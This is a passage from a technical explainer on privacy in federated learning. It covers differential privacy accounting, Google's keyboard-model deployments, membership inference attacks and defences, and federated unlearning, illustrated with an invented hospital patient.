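Specialists disagree about whether the ten points in the invented example count as a loss of privacy. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a response by experts in differential privacy and cryptography during a 2021 dispute over the US census, states one position in its title. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) criticises definitions that compare what an attacker knows before and after a release. Under such a definition, even the finding that smoking causes cancer would violate someone's privacy. Differential privacy avoids this problem by limiting only what depends on a person's own data.

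Han and Wang object in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees* that an accurate inference from other people's records can still disclose private information. If an insurer correctly concludes that Maria carries the gene variant and raises her premium, she pays the same amount whether the conclusion came from her record or from other people's.

Jayaraman and Evans take a position between these two. If the pattern is already public, they see no added risk in releasing the model, since an attacker could make the same guess without it. If the pattern isn't public, a model that beats imputation gives attackers new information, even when it has not memorised anyone's data.

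Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. When Maria decides whether to let the hospitals use her record, only the four points matter, because those are all her refusal would remove. When the hospitals decide whether to release the model, the ten points matter too, and they affect far more people. For example, an insurer could use the model to make a better guess about Maria's sister, who was never a patient at any of the ten hospitals and was never asked for consent.

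## Differential privacy: the guarantee and its use in deployed systems

Suppose several hospitals train a model together, and Maria, a patient at one of them, can either include her record or withhold it. Differential privacy limits how much more the model can learn about her if she includes it.

### The definition

Let $M$ be a training procedure that involves chance. Two datasets $D$ and $D'$ are neighbours if they differ by one contribution, such as Maria's record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbours and every set $S$ of possible models,

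$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Either dataset may be the one that includes Maria, so the limit applies in both directions. Suppose $S$ contains every model that gives her actual outcome a probability above 95%, and 10% of models trained without her record fall in $S$. With an epsilon of 1 and a negligible delta, at most 27% of models trained with her record can fall in $S$, because the limit is 10% multiplied by $e$, which is about 2.7. With an epsilon of 0.1, the limit is 11%.

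Delta allows for rare failures. A procedure that publishes each patient's record with probability delta, and otherwise reveals nothing, satisfies the definition with an epsilon of 0. But with 10,000 patients and a delta of one in 10,000, it publishes one record on average. Delta should therefore be far smaller than one divided by the number of people. Google uses a delta of $10^{-10}$ for its keyboard models, which learn from populations of up to about 17 million phones.

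### Clipping, noise and accounting

*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) adapted federated training to give this guarantee for everything one user contributes. The method adds clipping and noise to a round of federated averaging:

1. After training locally, each of the round's $m$ clients calculates its update $\Delta$, the change in the weights. If the update's length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) exceeds a limit $C$, the client scales it down to that length:

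$$\Delta'=\Delta\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}\right)$$

2. The server adds up the clipped updates and adds random noise to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $zC$.
3. The server divides the result by $m$ and applies it to the model.

Google has often used a noise multiplier $z$ of 7 and 6,500 phones per round. One phone can move the average by at most $C/6{,}500$, and the noise is seven times as large. But if all 6,500 phones push the model in the same direction, their combined effect can reach about 930 times the noise. The model can learn what many users have in common while the noise hides what only one of them typed.

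The same noise multiplier would work badly with ten hospitals as the clients, because even if all ten sent identical updates, their combined effect would be only 1.4 times the noise.

Developers could instead add noise once, to the finished weights, but they would need to know how much one contribution can change those weights. Jayaraman and Evans (2019) explain in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* that the usual way of calculating this does not work for neural networks. Clipping, by contrast, sets a known limit on each contribution in every round.

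Privacy loss accumulates over rounds, because an attacker who has kept every version of the model can combine the evidence. In one round, the noisy total follows one bell curve if a given client took part and another if it did not. The centres of the curves are at most $C$ apart and their standard deviation is $7C$, so they are at most one seventh of a standard deviation apart. If the server draws fresh noise each time, a client that joins $k$ rounds is at most as detectable as it would be in a single round with curves $\sqrt{k}/7$ standard deviations apart.

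Google reports half the square of this distance, called $\rho$, which adds up from round to round. A standard formula converts it to epsilon, though more exact methods give slightly smaller values:

$$\rho=\frac{k}{2z^2},\qquad \varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\,\ln(1/\delta)}$$

With $z=7$ and a delta of $10^{-10}$, a phone has an epsilon of about 1 if it joins one round and about 2 if it joins four. A hospital that joins all 1,000 rounds would have an epsilon of about 41.

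### Noise that partly cancels

Fresh noise added in every round also accumulates in the model. After 2,000 rounds, the total is about 45 times that of a single round. Less noise is needed if clients are chosen at random and the choice is kept secret, because an attacker then cannot know which rounds to examine. This is difficult with phones because they join only when idle, charging and on Wi-Fi.

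Google's solution is correlated noise, which McMahan and Thakurta explain in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022). The server adds noise in one round and subtracts some of it in later rounds. Each update is noisier than it would be with independent noise, but the running total, which determines the final model, stays closer to its noise-free value. *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (2023) supports this with a proof.

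The subtraction makes a single contribution easier to detect, so the simple formula for $\rho$ no longer applies. The guarantee now also depends on how many rounds pass before the same phone takes part again. Google therefore makes each phone wait, usually for one to six days.

### Why later use cannot weaken the guarantee

The same epsilon and delta apply to the result of attacking the final model, compressing it or building it into an app. This is because each result comes from some set $S$ of models, and the definition already limits the probability of every such set. This post-processing property covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, and attackers who hold the weights or know every other person's data.

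The privacy accounting for Google's method treats every round's noisy total as public. The same limit on leakage therefore applies whether an attacker is a former client that kept every earlier version of the model or someone who has only the last one.

The property holds only if the later step does not use Maria's data again. If the hospitals train two models on her record, each with an epsilon of 2, the two together have an epsilon of up to 4. Choosing training settings by trial and error on private data can also weaken the guarantee. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) leave a modest amount of such tuning out of the figures they published in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*.

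A model can still learn population patterns, such as the link between a blood marker and a poor response, because removing one contribution barely changes a finding based on thousands of patients.

### Who adds the noise

Clients can also add noise, not just the server. Suppose 10,000 clients take part in a round, and protecting each of them requires noise of $7C$ in the sum of their updates.

| Who adds noise | Noise in the total | What the server sees | Does the guarantee cover the final model? |
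|---|---|---|---|
| Each client, enough to protect its own update | $700C$ | Noisy individual updates | Yes |
| The server | $7C$ | Exact individual updates | Yes, if the server really adds the noise |
| The server, after secure aggregation | $7C$ | The exact total | Yes, on the same condition |
| The clients jointly, within secure aggregation | $7C$ | The noisy total | Yes, if enough clients add their share |
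| Nobody, with secure aggregation alone | None | The exact total | No |

Clients that do not trust the server can each add the full $7C$ of noise. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of clients, so the total is 100 times as noisy as it needs to be. If the clients share the task, each adds only $0.07C$. That is too little to protect a single update, so secure aggregation has to hide the updates until the server has summed them. If a third of the clients drop out, the total noise falls to about $5.7C$ and the guarantee weakens, unless the designers allowed for dropouts.

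Xu and colleagues combined secure aggregation with noise added by the server for two keyboard models. Secure aggregation works with whole numbers, and rounding can make a clipped update slightly longer than $C$, so they calculated the guarantee using a limit slightly above $C$. Training was notably slower.

Hospitals can also add noise while training on their own patients' records. Each hospital's noise then protects its own patients in the final model. If a hospital adds no noise, its patients get no reliable guarantee from the noise its partners add.

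### What the guarantee allows an attacker

An attacker who tests for Maria's record calls her a member after seeing some models and a non-member after seeing others. Let $S$ be the set of models that lead to the answer "member". If the hospitals used her record, the probability of that answer is the true-positive rate. If they did not, it is the false-positive rate. The definition therefore gives

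$$\text{true-positive rate}\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{false-positive rate}+\delta$$

Here the rates are over repeated training runs for one person, so the limit holds for every patient separately, including the most exposed.

Epsilon also limits the likelihood ratio to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from rare failures that delta allows. The ratio of 20 in Maria's invented example is possible only if epsilon is at least 3, leaving those failures aside. The next table also ignores delta.

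| Epsilon | Most members an attack can find at 1% false positives | Highest chance of membership after the attack, from a prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 55% | 36% |
| 8 | Over 99.9% | 97% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 99.6% |

At an epsilon of 10, the multiplier is about 22,000. The formula therefore restricts only attacks that wrongly flag fewer than one in 22,000 non-members.

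### Why attacks fail where the limit would let them succeed

Attacks on models with an epsilon of 10 or more often find very little. Jayaraman and Evans found this in 2019 when they attacked logistic regression models and neural networks trained on two datasets. They judged the guarantees "essentially meaningless" at settings that kept the models accurate, yet the attacks revealed relatively little. Settings with strong guarantees made the models useless. Their attacks were older and weaker than LiRA, so the low leakage they measured is weaker evidence of privacy today than it was in 2019.

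Part of the gap exists because the guarantee has to hold for the worst possible record and against an attacker who has seen every round and knows everyone else's data. In practice, a record may shift the model by less than the full clipping limit, or in the same direction as many other records, and an attacker may have only the final model.

Another part comes from describing the guarantee with a single epsilon and delta. In *Your Privacy Depends on Others*, Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues (2026) point out that most procedures satisfy the definition for a range of pairs, where a smaller epsilon requires a larger delta. They give examples of training procedures that all have an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 0.08 but allow attackers different degrees of success.

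For normally distributed noise without secret sampling, the whole range follows from $\rho$. The best possible attack has to distinguish two bell curves that are $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations apart, as LiRA does, so

$$\text{true-positive rate}\;\le\;\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\text{false-positive rate})+\sqrt{2\rho}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. This limit is much tighter at high epsilons. With an epsilon of 10 and Google's delta of $10^{-10}$, the curves are about 1.5 standard deviations apart, and an attack can find at most 19% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. With the same epsilon and a delta of $10^{-5}$, the curves are 2 standard deviations apart, as they were for Maria, and the limit rises to 37%.

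Any remaining gap is evidence of safety only against attacks that people have tried. A successful attack sets a lower bound on epsilon. For example, finding 5% of members at a 1% false positive rate requires an epsilon of at least $\ln 5$, or about 1.6. A failed attack doesn't set an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed. In the NIST event, one attack found no members at an epsilon of 200 while another found four of 13.

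### The unit of privacy

Knolle and colleagues showed that a record-level guarantee weakens for a patient with several records. If Maria has ten records, removing her means removing all ten. Each removal can change a probability by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a record-level epsilon of 1 becomes a patient-level epsilon of 10 for her.

Delta also grows with the size of the group. In *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020) calculate that an epsilon of 1 and a delta of $10^{-8}$ for one user become an epsilon of 16 and a delta of 0.53 for a group of 16. A delta that large leaves the group with almost no guarantee.

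Federated averaging makes it easy to protect everything a phone user contributes, because each phone combines all its examples into one update before clipping. However, Google's privacy guarantee applies to each phone rather than each person, so someone who types on two phones contributes two updates, and their epsilon can be twice the published figure.

For hospitals, the natural unit to protect is the patient. Protecting a whole hospital requires so much noise that ten hospitals could learn little together, as the earlier calculation shows. To protect patients, each hospital has to combine all of a patient's records before clipping. A patient who attended two of the hospitals contributes twice unless the hospitals coordinate, which is hard without sharing patient lists.

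Some researchers propose letting each person choose an epsilon. One method then uses people's records less often during training if they choose a small epsilon. Kaiser and colleagues found that this method uses everyone else's records more often to keep the batches the same size. A person's risk therefore depends on what other people choose, even though the promised epsilon and delta still hold. A group of participants could choose their settings to raise someone else's risk, and the researchers' attacks succeeded against 62% of the people they targeted.

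### Google's first production test

Google's keyboard, Gboard, has the longest public record of using differential privacy in federated learning. In 2020, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a Spanish next-word prediction model with 1.3 million weights on users' phones. Training took 2,000 rounds over three weeks, with 20,000 phones in each round. The model's first suggestion was right 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.2% for the non-neural model it replaced.

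To test for memorisation, the researchers added 189 artificial phones to the real ones. These held 27 canaries, each made of five random Spanish words, mixed with ordinary sentences. Each artificial phone took part in about 1,150 rounds, at least ten times as often as any real phone. They counted a canary as extracted if, given its first two words, a search of the model ranked the correct ending in the top five.

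| Phones holding the canary | One copy per phone | 14 copies per phone | 200 copies per phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The search never recovered a canary that only one phone held, even when the canary made up all 200 of the phone's sentences. The researchers describe these canaries as far from memorised, but the model had probably retained a trace of one. It ranked that canary about 1,600th among 2 million random endings, and the chance that any of nine unmemorised canaries would rank so high is below 1%. However, the artificial phone took part far more often than a real one would. The researchers also trained the model only once, so the individual counts are uncertain.

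They did not claim a formal guarantee. The noise was only 0.8 times the most one phone could contribute, so a useful epsilon depended on choosing phones at random from a population of known size. Epsilon would have been 5.4 with 4 million phones, their best estimate of the population, and 9.9 with 2 million. They could not prove either figure because the server could neither count the phones exactly nor choose them at random.

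### From the first guarantee to the latest models

Correlated noise removed the need to select phones at random. In February 2022, McMahan and Thakurta announced a Spanish-language model with a $\rho$ of 0.81, which they believed was the first production neural network trained directly on user data with a formal guarantee. Google later reported its epsilon as 8.9. Training took 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 phones per round, and each phone could take part at most once a day.

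By 2023, Xu and colleagues had trained more than 20 keyboard models this way, and Google required differential privacy for every new one. In five European languages, the new models replaced simpler ones based on counts of word sequences, and accuracy rose by 8% to 12%. The comparison in American English, Indian English and Brazilian Portuguese better shows how differential privacy affects performance, because the old models there were neural networks trained without it. Accuracy in those languages rose by 0.1% to 0.4%, and the share of suggestions that users picked changed by between −0.4% and +0.2%.

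These results do not show that the noise does not reduce accuracy, because Google first trained the new models on public web text, which can raise accuracy and offset some of the loss. McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, made a more controlled comparison in a simulation with Stack Overflow posts. Reducing epsilon from 8 to 2 lowered next-word accuracy from about 24.9% to 23.1%.

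In *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Xu and Zhang (2024) reported on more than 30 language models in over 15 countries, with epsilons from 0.994 to 13.69. Google achieved the lowest value partly by using over 12,000 phones per round and letting each phone take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. With more phones per round, more noise can be added without hiding the patterns their updates share. In a later test in Brazil, almost doubling both the number of phones per round and the noise lowered epsilon from 1.25 to 0.98 with no loss of accuracy.

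The next table shows some of the models that McMahan, Xu and Zhang list as launched. The last column gives the result of the bell-curve formula for each model's $\rho$. The population figures are Google's estimates.

| Language and country | Phones in the population | Epsilon | $\rho$ | Most members an attack can find at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 1.23 | 0.022 | 1.7% |
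| Indonesian, Indonesia | 8.9 million | 2.74 | 0.099 | 3.0% |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.2 million | 4.0 | 0.202 | 4.5% |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.8 million | 8.19 | 0.749 | 14% |
| Spanish, Mexico | 10.0 million | 11.58 | 1.39 | 25% |

A large population helps because each phone can wait longer between rounds, but Mexico shows that size alone is not enough. By May 2025, Google had replaced all its remaining federated language models with differentially private ones.

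### Letting outsiders check the server

In all these systems, users had to trust Google to add the noise. With effort, they could inspect the software on their phones, but they could not see what the server did. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that Google now uses for keyboard models. It builds on a design that Google first used to compute statistics, described in *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024).

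The new system relies on trusted execution environments, protected areas of a server's processor whose contents even the server's operator should not be able to read. It works as follows:

1. Google publishes the training program in a public log, where outsiders can check how it clips and adds noise.
2. Before uploading anything, a phone checks that the log contains the rules for using its data.
3. The phone encrypts its training data and uploads them.
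4. A separate protected service releases the decryption key only to the published program.
5. The program trains the model inside the protected area and releases only noisy results.

Phones therefore no longer do the training, and instead send their raw data elsewhere in encrypted form. This would not count as federated learning under the older definition, which requires clients to keep their raw data. Google redefined the term in 2024 to emphasise clients' control over their data.

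Because all the data is available in advance, the program can space out each phone's contributions as widely as possible. For a Japanese model, the new system collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days, whereas the old one had reached 8.5 million in 38 days. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, the maximum number of times any phone took part fell from eight to three. As a result, the new system could reach the same guarantee with a noise multiplier of 5.2 instead of 9.5.

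Google then compared a new English model with the one in use, on 3.5 million phones each. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected did not change noticeably, while $\rho$ fell from 0.641 to 0.215. Daly and colleagues call this a privacy budget three times smaller. Epsilon falls by a smaller factor, from roughly 7.5 to 4.1, judging by Google's conversions for other models. By the bell-curve formula, the largest share of members an attack could identify at a 1% false positive rate falls from 12% to 4.7%.

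The public log lets outsiders confirm that the program adds the noise, as long as someone reads the log and the hardware works as intended. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted execution environments have known weaknesses. A break-in could expose the uploaded data, which is more serious than a leak from the final model. The system has so far trained models of up to 10 million weights, far smaller than the language models that hospitals fine-tune.

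### Is an epsilon of 10 worth having?

Xu and Zhang call an epsilon of 10 "reasonable" and an epsilon of 1 "strong", while Jayaraman and Evans call the guarantees that came with accurate models meaningless. The basic formula supports Jayaraman and Evans, because a guarantee with an epsilon of 10 would still allow an attacker to identify nearly every member of the training set at a 1% false-positive rate.

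McMahan and Thakurta defend even very weak guarantees because any guarantee requires a limit on each user's influence. The canary experiments of Thakkar and colleagues support this argument, since clipping, which imposes that limit, greatly reduced memorisation on its own, and adding noise made little further difference. McMahan and Thakurta also note that their guarantee, with a $\rho$ of 0.81, is stronger than the one the US Census Bureau chose for 2020, with a $\rho$ of 2.63. This comparison is less persuasive because it shows only that another institution accepted a weaker guarantee.

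The bell-curve formula settles part of the dispute by showing that, for Google's models, an epsilon near 10 still rules out any attack that identifies more than about a fifth of members at a 1% false positive rate. This protection is meaningful, though far from strong. The same epsilon may rule out much less with a larger delta or another training procedure, so users need more than epsilon. If developers also published delta, the unit of privacy, the type of noise and $\rho$, others could calculate the limit themselves.

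The other half of the 2019 criticism, that strong guarantees make models useless, no longer holds for keyboards with millions of users. It may still hold for small federations. In de Carvalho Bertoli's simulation of the NIST models, an epsilon of 10 often left the models no better than guessing. McMahan and Thakurta themselves wrote in 2022 that they were far from being able to say the approach was possible for most models or products.

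### Whose secret is a phrase?

A per-user guarantee relies on each secret appearing in only one user's data, which is often untrue of text. If Maria, her sister and two friends all type about her diagnosis, removing Maria's phone leaves three copies of the information, so the guarantee for her phone does little to stop the model from learning it. For the four phones together, epsilon is up to four times the published figure.

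In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, the search recovered canaries only when several phones held them. The researchers argue that it can be desirable for a model to learn a phrase many people use. A keyboard needs common expressions to be useful, and a model that ignored everything typed by only a small group would serve that group badly.

A regional saying and the door code of a shared office may each appear on 16 phones. Differential privacy treats them alike because its guarantee depends on the number of contributors, not on what the text means. Making the whole group the unit of privacy would protect the door code, but it would require much more noise and keep the model from learning the saying. Google's models have a separate safeguard, a fixed vocabulary of roughly 10,000 to 30,000 words, so they cannot suggest a password or rare surname that is not on the list. A fixed vocabulary would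 not protect a secret made of ordinary words.

Clinical notes have the same problem. A letter about a patient, Maria, may mention that her sister has the same gene variant, and the sister's own file may say so too. A guarantee for each patient would cover all of Maria's records, but the sister's privacy would also depend on what the hospitals wrote about her in those records.

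## Protections without a formal guarantee, during training and afterwards

Differential privacy usually reduces a model's accuracy, and the loss is greater for a federation of ten hospitals than for a keyboard app with millions of users. Many developers therefore use protections that have no formal guarantee. Some change how the model trains, so their effect stays in the weights even when the model is copied. Others restrict what people can see of a finished model, and these fail once an attacker has a copy. The only evidence that either kind works is that the attacks people have tried are less successful.

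### Fitting the records less closely

Regularisation techniques limit how closely a model fits its training records. Dropout switches off random parts of the network at each training step, weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, and data augmentation trains on altered copies of each image. All three narrow the gap in confidence between members and non-members, which is the signal LiRA measures.

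Jebreel and Sánchez measured the effect on accuracy as well as on leakage:

| Data | Training | Accuracy on new records | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | More regularisation | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | More regularisation, pre-trained model | 97.0% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 69.3% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | More regularisation | 68.2% | 3.1% |
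| CIFAR-100 | More regularisation, pre-trained model | 83.6% | 2.4% |
| Shopping records | Standard | 94.9% | 4.5% |
| Shopping records | More regularisation | 93.2% | 0.8% |

Regularisation cut the share of members found by a factor of four to five and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Starting from a pre-trained model reduced leakage further and raised accuracy, though part of that gain may come from using a different network. The pre-training data were public photographs. If hospitals pre-trained on other patients' records instead, some of the risk would shift to those patients.

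Early stopping alone gave much less protection. It was already part of the standard training, which kept the version of each model with the best accuracy on held-out images, and LiRA still found 10.3% of members on CIFAR-10. Stopping sooner would presumably reduce leakage, but the model would also learn less.

These figures are averages over all members. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) finds that records far from the centre of their class stay vulnerable even in models that do not overfit. The RelaxLoss method can also fail to protect individual records, because it acts on the average loss of a batch. When that average falls below a chosen level, RelaxLoss takes a training step in reverse to raise it, but the model can still memorise one record in a batch with a high average loss. Aerni and colleagues tested RelaxLoss on deliberately mislabelled images, which stand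 in for the most exposed records, and LiRA identified at least about 30% of them at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

### Cleaning the data before training

Removing duplicates reduces how often the model trains on the same information. This could help a great deal, since repeated clinical notes were far more exposed in the extraction experiments than those that appeared only once. Those experiments did not measure how much removing duplicates from a hospital's files would reduce accuracy.

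A search for exact copies will miss letters that repeat most of Maria's history and add a new paragraph at the end. Each hospital can also remove duplicates only from its own files, so if two hospitals hold the same referral letter about her, neither can find the other's copy without comparing data. Even a record that appears only once can leak.

Removing names and addresses makes extraction less harmful, because a reproduced letter no longer names the person it is about. It should reduce accuracy only slightly, since a name rarely helps to predict an outcome. But other details can still identify someone. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) gives the example of postcode, sex and age, which together may match one person in a public register.

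Removing identifiers does little to prevent membership inference, because the attacker already has the record and knows whose it is. In Knolle and colleagues' study, the skin photographs that were highly vulnerable to this attack carried no patient identifiers.

### Distillation into a second model

In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs, then releases only the student. The student is meant to learn the teacher's general knowledge without its memory of individual records. Aerni and colleagues tested two versions on CIFAR-10, and both kept accuracy at about 92% to 93%.

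The first, SELENA, splits the training data into overlapping parts and trains a teacher model on each. For each record, a student model then learns only from teachers that did not train on it. The SELENA paper proves that these teachers' answers about a record reveal nothing about whether that record was in the data.

The proof does not account for similar records. Suppose Maria has two nearly identical scans and one carries the wrong diagnosis. When the student learns from the correctly labelled scan, some of its teachers will have trained on the other one and will pass the wrong diagnosis on to the student. Aerni and colleagues' attack found 13.8% of mislabelled images at a 0.1% false-positive rate. It found 52.7% when each image had a duplicate that was in the training data half the time, so it succeeded almost whenever the duplicate was present.

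The other version, data-free distillation, trains the student only on synthetic images. The attack found 72.2% of the mislabelled images even though the synthetic images look nothing like private data, which some researchers had offered as evidence of privacy.

Distilling a federation's final model protects records only from people outside the federation, because the clients already received the teacher in the last round.

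### Clients that defend together

Defences designed for federated learning mostly protect the updates and earlier versions of the model, as Bai and colleagues found in their 2024 survey. A newer method also tries to reduce what the model memorises. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *United We Defend*, propose that some clients form a coalition, for example several hospitals under one management. It works as follows:

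1. In each round, every member of the coalition trains only on records from certain classes. The members divide the classes so that together they cover all of them with little overlap. Each member's share shrinks over time, from 50 of 100 classes to 20 in the CIFAR-100 test.
2. From the tenth round, each member brings back some of the excluded records that improve the model most, with a penalty for overconfident predictions on them.
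3. The members add noise to their updates that cancels out in the average.

The noise hides individual updates from the server but, like the masks in secure aggregation, does not change the final model. So any protection of that model has to come from the restrictions on training.

The researchers tested the method in a federation of ten clients against seven attacks that follow the model through training. Without a defence, the attacks had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.89 on CIFAR-100. When two clients cooperated, the range fell to 0.50–0.58 and the model's accuracy dropped from 46% by about one percentage point. With all ten cooperating, accuracy dropped by four points, compared with 14 to 21 for three other defences. Local training took about 1.4 times as long.

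None of these tests attacked the final model alone. That model should memorise less than usual, because clients trained on most records only about half as often. The closest test targeted the average of the coalition's models, with mixed results. With a coalition of two, one attack's AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.56, but the share of members it found at a 0.1% false-positive rate rose from 1.5% to 5.5%. The method may therefore protect typical records but leave a few others more exposed, possibly because the records it brings back are often outliers, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge are more vulnerable.

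The method also suits tasks with many classes. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten, restricting the classes lowered accuracy by seven points before the members added any records back. A chemotherapy model that predicts just whether a patient responds would give the hospitals only two classes to divide.

### Hiding scores and limiting access

An operator can round a model's probabilities or hide them, but rounding gives the least protection to the patients most at risk. In the earlier invented example, models gave Maria's outcome a probability of about 95% if they had trained on her record and 73% if they had not. Rounding to the nearest 10% turns these into 100% and 70%, which an attacker can still tell apart. For the patient with a typical illness, both probabilities round to 100%, but that patient's risk was already low.

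A defence called HAMP trains the model to be less confident, then replaces its probabilities with random ones that keep the categories in the same order. Against HAMP, the LiRA attack found only 2.1% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Aerni and colleagues then designed an attack that ignores the probabilities. They submitted 18 shifted and mirrored copies of each image and noted which ones the model classified correctly. Using reference models, they trained a simple classifier to recognise the pattern of right and wrong answers that members produce. This label-only attack found almost three times as many members as LiRA.

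The label-only attack works because hiding the scores does not change the model. The model still labels altered copies of members correctly more often than altered copies of non-members, and the operator has to return some label for the model to be useful. The result also shows that label-only attacks can work at low false-positive rates, a question Carlini and colleagues had left open.

Query limits slow such attacks. At 18 queries per person, an account limited to 1,000 queries a day could still test about 55 people a day. The limit would hardly affect an attacker interested only in Maria.

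Keeping the weights private stops outsiders from running unlimited queries on their own copy, and sometimes also prevents a stronger attack. Aerni and colleagues tested image models trained by self-supervised learning, in which a network first learns to recognise altered copies of the same unlabelled image. Standard LiRA identified 5.8% of members. An attack adapted to this kind of training identified 7.1% without direct access to the inner network, and about three times as many as standard LiRA with it.

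None of these measures restrains a client, because every hospital in an ordinary federation already holds the weights and can pass them on. A public website that shows only labels protects Maria from the website's users, but the other nine hospitals can still test whether the model was trained on her record.

### Removing a client's data after training

Maria might withdraw her consent after the model is finished. Deleting her file would not change the model's weights, so the hospitals would need unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen data from a trained model. European data protection law gives them a month to act on a valid erasure request, or up to three in complex cases, according to *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025).

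The most thorough way to remove a person's data from a model is to retrain from the original starting weights without it. The new model then contains nothing learned from her record, unless a copy or a related note remains in someone else's file. But all the remaining clients have to repeat the training, and some of the original clients may have left.

The server cannot remove a client's influence just by subtracting its past updates, because the other clients' later updates depended on them. Suppose two hospitals train one weight that starts at 0. The value that fits best is 8 for hospital A's data and 2 for hospital B's, and in each round each hospital moves its copy of the weight halfway to its own best value.

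In round one, A adds 4 and B adds 1, so the average is 2.5. In round two, B starts from 2.5 and subtracts 0.25, because A's data have pulled the weight too high for B. If A now leaves and the server keeps only B's updates, the weight ends at 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Retraining with B alone would have given 1 after round one and 1.5 after round two.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, proposed a correction called FedEraser. During training, the server stores every client's updates at regular intervals. When a client leaves, the server rebuilds the model from the start:

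1. It applies the remaining clients' first stored updates as they are, since the original starting weights contain nothing from the departed client.
2. For each later stored round, the remaining clients train briefly on the rebuilt model to show in which direction they would now move it.
3. The server combines the new direction with the size of the old update, averages the results and applies them to the model.

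If $U$ is a client's stored update and $\hat U$ its new one, the corrected update is

$$\tilde U=\lVert U\rVert\,\frac{\hat U}{\lVert\hat U\rVert}$$

In the example, B would now move the weight up from 1. The stored update had a size of 0.25, so the weight ends at 1.25. This is closer to 1.5 than 0.75 was, but it still doesn't match the result of retraining.

Liu and colleagues had FedEraser store updates from every second round and halve the local training, which makes it about four times as fast as retraining. However, the server needs each client's separate updates, which secure aggregation is meant to hide. FedEraser also removes a whole client, so if only Maria withdraws, using it would discard the contributions of all her hospital's patients.

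Other methods need no stored history. *Federated Unlearning* (2022), which is not the paper by Liu and colleagues, describes one in which the departing client trains the model in reverse, increasing its error on that client's data while keeping it close to a model built from the other clients' copies. The other clients then repair the damage in a few ordinary training rounds, but this repair can undo the removal. *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* (2024) reports that models tend to drift back towards what they had unlearned, and proposes a way to limit this drift.

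Some newer methods can remove individual records. *FedCARE* (2026) reports 82.21% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after such a removal, compared with 82.52% after retraining. This shows that the method does little damage to the model, but not that the records are gone, because a model could be just as accurate with nothing removed.

### Checking that the removal worked

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish correctness, meaning that the server followed the agreed procedure, from completeness, meaning that no influence of the data remains. Cryptographic proofs, protected hardware and tamper-evident logs mainly address correctness. In *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026), for example, clients use hashes, short fingerprints of their contributions, to check that the server carried out a removal. If the removal procedure is only approximate, a proof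 that the server followed it can be valid even though traces of Maria's record remain.

Testing the model is a more direct way to check whether unlearning is complete. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026), a survey, describes VeriFi, a scheme in which a client plants markers and, after leaving, checks whether the model still responds to them. *Forgetting to Witness* (2026) combines planted records with membership inference. A planted record is easy to test for, but its disappearance does not prove that an ordinary patient's record is gone too.

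Membership tests can also be unreliable, because the attack may not suit the altered model. *Split Federated Unlearning* (2026) fitted its attack to the original model and kept it fixed. The paper rightly cautions that an AUC of 50% means only that this attack could not distinguish removed records from others, and does not certify forgetting.

*Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (2025) shows that a fixed test can miss traces left behind by approximate removal, though its models were trained without federation. Its attack looks for these traces, and its AUC was up to 1.78 times that of an attack based on LiRA. When records had been removed by training in reverse, the model's accuracy on them recovered by about 15 percentage points during the attack, which succeeded in up to 73% of cases. A method designed to erase the traces cut the recovery to 1.3 points and the success rate to at most 54%.

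Removal can also go too far. In the earlier example, Maria's score averaged 1 across models trained without her record. If reverse training pushes her score down to −2, the model predicts her outcome so much worse than those models that an attacker could infer that someone had asked for her removal.

### What the old and new models reveal together

Suppose the old model gives Maria a score of 3.5 and the new one gives her 1.1, while other patients' scores barely change. Anyone with both models can infer that her record was probably the one removed. The new model is an almost ideal reference model because it was trained on nearly the same data without her, and the attacker did not have to train it.

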